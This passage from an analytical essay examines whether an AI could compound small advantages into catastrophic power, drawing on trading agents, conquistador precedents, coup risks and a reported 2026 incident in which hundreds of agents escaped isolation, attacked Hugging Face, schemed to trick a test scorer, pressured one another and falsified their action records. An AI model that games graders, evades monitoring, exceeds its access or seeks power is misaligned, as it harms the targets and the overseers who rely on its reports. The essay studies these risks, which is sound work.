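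The largest record comes from agents that people used with their own money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent. The agents ran the open model Qwen3-235B, traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A later group of agents, which traded mostly with pretend money, showed no such ability either. That group lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

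These tests could miss real skill. Even a trader with an information ratio of 1.0 needs about four years for its results to be two standard errors above zero. Thousands of copies of one model also make many of the same mistakes, so they don't count as thousands of independent traders. And the agents were general-purpose models using public information, very different from the specialised systems that trading firms build.

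For now, though, the agents have some of the consistency that Mariven emphasises but no measurable edge. Other traders' programs are consistent too, so consistency may give the agents little advantage in a market unless they also have a signal that rivals lack.

### Profit without control

Medallion shows that an actor can make a fortune from signals too weak to matter individually. Markets suit this approach because a trader learns within minutes or days whether a forecast was right and can make thousands of similar bets a year. Governments make few major decisions. An actor forecasting 12 of them a year with a skill of 0.02 would have a ratio of 0.07, and would need a skill of about 0.29 to reach 1.0.

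An actor outside finance would have fewer bets than a trading firm, but might well have more skill at each. Competition among traders removes the easy patterns, which is why a skill of 0.02 is valuable in finance. Far fewer people compete to predict what one official or one company will do. Facebook Likes predicted people's incomes with a correlation of 0.43, although knowing someone's income is very different from being able to profit from it.

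Trading firms can also profit without controlling anybody. The person on the other side sells because the price suits them, and a fund that holds a share for two days has little say in how the company is run. Even on SEBI's account, Jane Street moved an index for only a few hours at a time, and the trades that moved it lost about 23 million dollars over 15 days. A single order from SEBI then barred the firm from the market until it had paid. Trading firms might still use their money to gain political influence, but that takes lawyers, lobbyists and allies, which skill at forecasting prices does not supply.

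## From many small advantages to catastrophic power

The last two steps of the superagent argument are that many small gains accumulate into very large power and that the actor uses this power harmfully. These are much stronger claims than that the actor can profit.

### What compounding requires

Small gains add up fastest when each one makes the next one larger. An actor that increases its resources by 1 per cent at every step has about 7.3 times as much after 200 steps (1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3). The resources could be money, allies, information or access to other people's computers. The calculation assumes that the actor can use every gain at the next step and that nobody responds.

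| What happens over 200 steps | Resources at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| The actor reinvests every gain and nobody responds | 7.3 times |
| The actor cannot reinvest its gains | 3 times |
| It reinvests, but opponents twice take half of what it has | 1.8 times |
| It reinvests, but opponents take half three times | 0.9 times |

An actor that starts with a thousandth of the resources in some field would still have less than 1 per cent of them after 200 steps, even though it had grown 7.3-fold. It would need about 700 steps to match everyone else put together, or about 1,400 if the others grew by half a per cent per step.

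A program that took one step an hour would finish about 700 steps in a month. But a step that depends on somebody signing a contract, changing their mind or passing a law takes days or months, however fast the program runs.

The risk of being stopped also compounds. If opponents have a 0.5 per cent chance of shutting the actor down at each step, the actor has a 37 per cent chance of completing 200 steps and a 3 per cent chance of completing 700. A slow accumulation of power therefore works only if opponents hardly ever notice it or can do little about it.

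Only some kinds of gains can be reinvested. An official who owes the actor a favour can introduce it to a second official, and what it learns from one negotiation may help in the next. By contrast, putting more money into a trading signal earns nothing extra once the trader's own orders have moved the price.

### Small forces that won empires

Some historical evidence suggests that a small actor can gain power very quickly. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes three Europeans who conquered far larger opponents within a few years of one another.

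| Conquest | European soldiers | Local divisions | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire, 1519–21 | About 500 at the start | Cities that resented Aztec rule | Smallpox, after he had first fled the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 | A civil war | Under way when he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Conflicts among local powers | Played no part |

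Kokotajlo accepts that the Europeans had better weapons and ships, but he thinks this explains only part of their success. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico, although they knew the country much better than the Spaniards did. He suspects the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise and how to win allies, while their opponents often misjudged them. The Inca emperor, for example, let Pizarro come close enough to kidnap him.

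Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that an AI might only need to exceed its opponents in cunning by as much as the conquistadors exceeded theirs. It might not need godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It might not even need new physical technology, only better software for things like drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda. In a world full of AI systems that people control, one that was somewhat better than the rest might have enough of an advantage.

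A small advantage can become a large one if it builds up over time, as happens when a virus spreads. A strain that infects 10 per cent more people than other strains in each round of infection goes from one case in 10,000 to half of all cases in about 97 rounds. But the advantage has to last, and people who notice the new strain can respond, for instance with a vaccine made for it.

Cortés gained most of his force by winning over a few cities that already had armies, not by small steps of this kind. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. His force had grown at least 160-fold in two years, which would have taken more than 500 steps at 1 per cent each. The precedent therefore supports the claim about dealing with several parties better than it supports the claim about compounding.

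The allies also had their own reasons for fighting. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, supplying tens of thousands of warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among native peoples. On this view, the Spaniards joined a conflict they had not created, and they could not have won without it.

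This weakens the picture of a few brilliant outsiders manipulating everybody, but the precedent is still relevant. Many countries and companies have rivals who would welcome a capable ally. According to Carballo, the Tlaxcaltecs also misunderstood the alliance. They were used to victorious cities that taxed the others but left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was building an empire that it ruled directly. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies. People who deal with an AI might make a similar mistake if they assume it will behave like the human partners they know.

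The other main objection concerns disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, says that smallpox helped Cortés as much as arms and strategy did. In reply to comments on his essay, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that Albuquerque succeeded without it.

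The disagreement is about how much an epidemic weakens a state. Even with nine tenths of their soldiers lost to disease, the Aztecs would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. But a state that has just lost many of its people and leaders may be unable to organise its defence, so its strength can fall by much more than its population. In that case the precedent would apply mainly to societies already in chaos.

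Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes. One striking failure was that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés. He took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. One possible reason is that Florida had no empire with a ruler to capture or discontented subjects to recruit.

The comparison with AI is also weaker if the conquistadors' cunning came from experience, because no AI has experience of taking over a country. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience, but that is part of what the precedent was supposed to show. He acknowledges such limits, saying that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

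### Power from inside an institution

An AI adviser may be able to use a state from within, without having to defeat it as a conqueror would. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they rely on the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

He later helped write a detailed version of this idea, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company's AI systems take over its research and secretly develop their own goals. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI gains most of its authority by being useful. It advises the company and the government, and officials let it run more and more because they fear falling behind China. It then works with its Chinese counterpart on a joint successor, which both governments believe will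 guarantee peace. Eventually the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The middle of that story fits the superagent argument well, because the AI gains power through trust and many separate relationships. The rest depends on spectacular abilities, first in research and then in weapons, which the superagent argument is not supposed to need. As a scenario, the story can show that its steps fit together, but not how likely they are.

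In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider how people could use AI to seize a state. This has always taken the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into systems that appear neutral, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

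Knowing people slightly better could help a plotter keep a plot secret. Suppose the plotter has to sound out 20 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The plot then has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. If better information about each officer reduces the risk to 1 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent. If AI does so much of the work that only five officers need to know, the chance is 77 per cent even without better information.

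Using AI instead of people seems easier to achieve than identifying who would stay silent about a coup. Research on digital traces suggests that models can find out where an officer lives and what the officer does for a living, but there is little evidence that they can predict who would keep a coup secret. The only comparable obstacle to using AI instead of people is that AI cannot yet do most of the jobs in an army or a ministry.

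People could also lose their influence without a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual route in which institutions hand over more and more important decisions to AI until there is no realistic way to take them back. The paper adds that handing over decisions does not by itself have this result, since people may keep the right to overrule a system, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

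### Harm made of innocent acts

Power built from many small acts may be hard to notice because each act looks innocent. An actor might buy some shares, recommend a candidate for a job, pay for a study and offer two ministries slightly different advice. Most of these acts are legal, and each may have an honest explanation.

A superagent can read people by combining many weak signals, and others can detect it the same way if they see enough of its acts. Suppose it carries out 1,000 acts, each as weakly suspicious as one of the leaker's late logins, and the acts give independent evidence. An observer who saw all of them would gain about 16.6 nats on average, enough to raise the odds that something is wrong from 1:1,000 to about 16,000:1. But if 50 organisations each see 20 of the acts, each gains only about a third of a nat on average, which raises its odds to about 1:720, too low to give any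 of them a reason to investigate.

The organisations could pool their records, but companies guard their data and privacy law often restricts sharing. Pooling would also lead to false accusations if the signals shared innocent causes. Regulators can detect wrongdoing when one body sees all the relevant records. SEBI's case against Jane Street rests on the pattern of trades in two markets, because no single purchase of bank shares would have shown anything wrong.

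### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman claim that people assisted by AI could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals. To support this, they imagine two firms with equally good AI engineers, one led by a human chief executive with AI advisers and the other run entirely by AI. Since the engineers are equally good, the AI firm's only advantage is in long-term strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to add little.

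Barak and Edelman also doubt that anyone would let an AI use such an advantage. An AI adviser can explain a proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can check. An AI chief executive might pursue a plan that nobody else understands and that brings benefits only at the end. They doubt that sensible boards would trust it blindly. They also expect people to use AI for defence, for example to write software mathematically proven to be secure.

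AI Impacts replies that people with AI tools are unlikely to close the gap, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It accepts that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected.

A small advantage matters more if rivals can't copy it. If an AI firm improves by 1 per cent at every step and its rivals never copy the improvements, it is 7.3 times ahead after 200 steps. If they copy each improvement ten steps later, it is never more than about 10 per cent ahead. A superagent's private knowledge of 10,000 people is harder to copy than products and prices, which everyone can see, though a rival might be able to buy an AI that could collect the same knowledge.

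People may also slow down their own side. If a person takes a day to approve each decision, a rival AI that decides every hour makes 24 decisions for each one the person approves. Letting the person's own AI act without approval removes the delay, but it also gives up the human control that Barak and Edelman's first firm is supposed to have. Competition could therefore lead people to hand over the decisions they were trying to keep.

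AI systems that serve different parties might hold one another in check, since a superagent also leaves traces that its rivals' systems could read. But Kokotajlo expects that AI systems could take over even while competing fiercely, because the conquistadors won despite fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. The check also fails if the systems cooperate against the people they serve, as the two governments' systems do in *AI 2027*.

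### Organisations that already act like superagents

Large organisations follow thousands of matters at once, keep more records than any individual could remember, and plan years ahead. Mariven already counts some of them as partly superagentic. No large organisation has taken over the world, which suggests that these abilities alone are not enough to do so.

Large organisations are a less reassuring comparison than they seem, because each faces others of similar ability. The absence of a winner may be due more to this balance than to limits on what their abilities can achieve. Organisations also fall well short of Mariven's ideal, since departments withhold information from one another, employees pursue their own careers, and anyone who objects to a plan can leak it. Copies of a single AI system might avoid many of these problems.

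The British East India Company is an example of a company conquering a country. In 1757 its commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey with about 3,000 men. He had secretly made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who held his troops back. Eight years later the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the income to pay for further expansion. Clive's deal helped the company gain power that it then used to gain more, which is the kind of compounding the superagent argument depends on.

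But the company also had a royal charter, warships and an army. An AI system cannot hold office or own a business in its own name, and it runs on computers that belong to somebody else. It would have to act through people it had persuaded, hired or deceived. That is possible, since the conquistadors relied on local allies for most of their soldiers, but anyone the AI approached might refuse or tell others. Governments can also freeze an account or bar a firm from a market, as SEBI did with Jane Street, and clever inference cannot prevent that.

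The East India Company also came under political control eventually. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. By then, the company had ruled millions of people for about a century, so an eventual correction may still come far too late for those affected.

The first dangerous AI agents may also be worse at long campaigns than at other tasks. Barak and Edelman point out that current training methods suit short-term goals, whose results developers can grade quickly. Early agents would then be able to write code, break into computers or hold thousands of conversations before they could combine these acts into a plan for gaining power. They would be more likely to cause clumsy incidents that people would notice and have time to respond to.

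### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and much less to steal the answers.

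Many of the tasks in the test were impossible, so agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject those answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

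The agents' organisation was more impressive than their strategy. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. One agent with a large remaining budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues think that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability could not have, even over a very long run. This was more than many agents doing the same thing, because they divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries.

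It is still not the kind of strategy towards several parties that the superagent argument requires. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, with similar tasks and a common aim, so they hardly needed to work out what the others wanted. They also did not play the people at Hugging Face off against anyone. They occasionally requested access to private data, but mostly treated the company as a set of computers to break into.

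The closest thing to such a strategy was how agents recruited one another. Some experiments carried a high risk that the agent running them would fail its own task. Like good negotiators, recruiters approached the agents with the least to lose, those with little budget left, and pressed them to volunteer. In one case, a recruiter pointed out that the recruit's own score was already lost. But the recruiters could easily understand the recruits, because they were mostly copies of the same model, and many agents were willing to help without any pressure. Coordination also sometimes broke down into duplicated work and conflict.

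The incident contains a small example of compounding. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and what one agent discovered was soon available to all. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the agents on the message board joined in. But the number of agents rose largely because OpenAI started more of them for its test. Many then stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. The agents had no resources of their own to keep running.

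OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate either claim. But they found that the agents had developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that at least 7 per cent of the records they examined contained falsifications, all apparently small tests. In the cases they saw, the falsifications were aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. A later group of agents trying to fool people might use the same techniques to stay hidden inside an AI company, where it could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring.

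The investigators' account is uncertain. The records were so extensive that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the model they used was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have overstated how well the attacking agents coordinated.

### Misuse, or an AI with its own goals

The harmful actor in the sixth link could be a person using AI or an AI pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two cases because they have different causes and need different safeguards. Misuse can begin with a system that works as its makers intended. The conditions they list for the autonomous case include capability, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for all of them.

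The July incident meets only some of these conditions. The agents had considerable ability and obtained access that nobody had given them. But they could not keep themselves running, their strategy relied on a false assumption, and their aim was to pass a test. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted lasting power over people.

At present, the evidence fits human misuse of AI better than an AI gaining power on its own. Every actor in this section that turned small advantages into lasting power was human, and so were the owners of the trading firms. People already have long-term aims, money, legal rights and contacts, which an AI would first have to acquire. A person who uses AI to read opponents, run many conversations at once and replace unreliable helpers needs only some of the links in the argument to be strong.

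But the autonomous version has become harder to dismiss as speculation. In AISI's tests and at OpenAI, agents deceived or attacked real people and organisations without anyone telling them to. To go from there to seeking power, agents would need goals that outlast a single task and much better planning. They may gain both as developers build them for longer work.

Neither version leads directly to the worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Inferring secrets and bargaining with many parties could plausibly contribute to the third. Killing everyone would also take physical means, such as the biological weapons used at the end of *AI 2027*. A successful coup would be a catastrophe for the country, but it would be permanent only if the new rulers could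 prevent every later attempt to remove them. AI might help them do so, because regimes have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and machines used in place of soldiers might not refuse.

In practice the two versions can overlap. Suppose a chief executive tells an agent to do whatever it takes to win a government contract, and the agent decides on its own to blackmail an official. A safeguard would miss this if it only checked whether the user had asked for anything illegal, or only checked whether the agent was pursuing its own goals.
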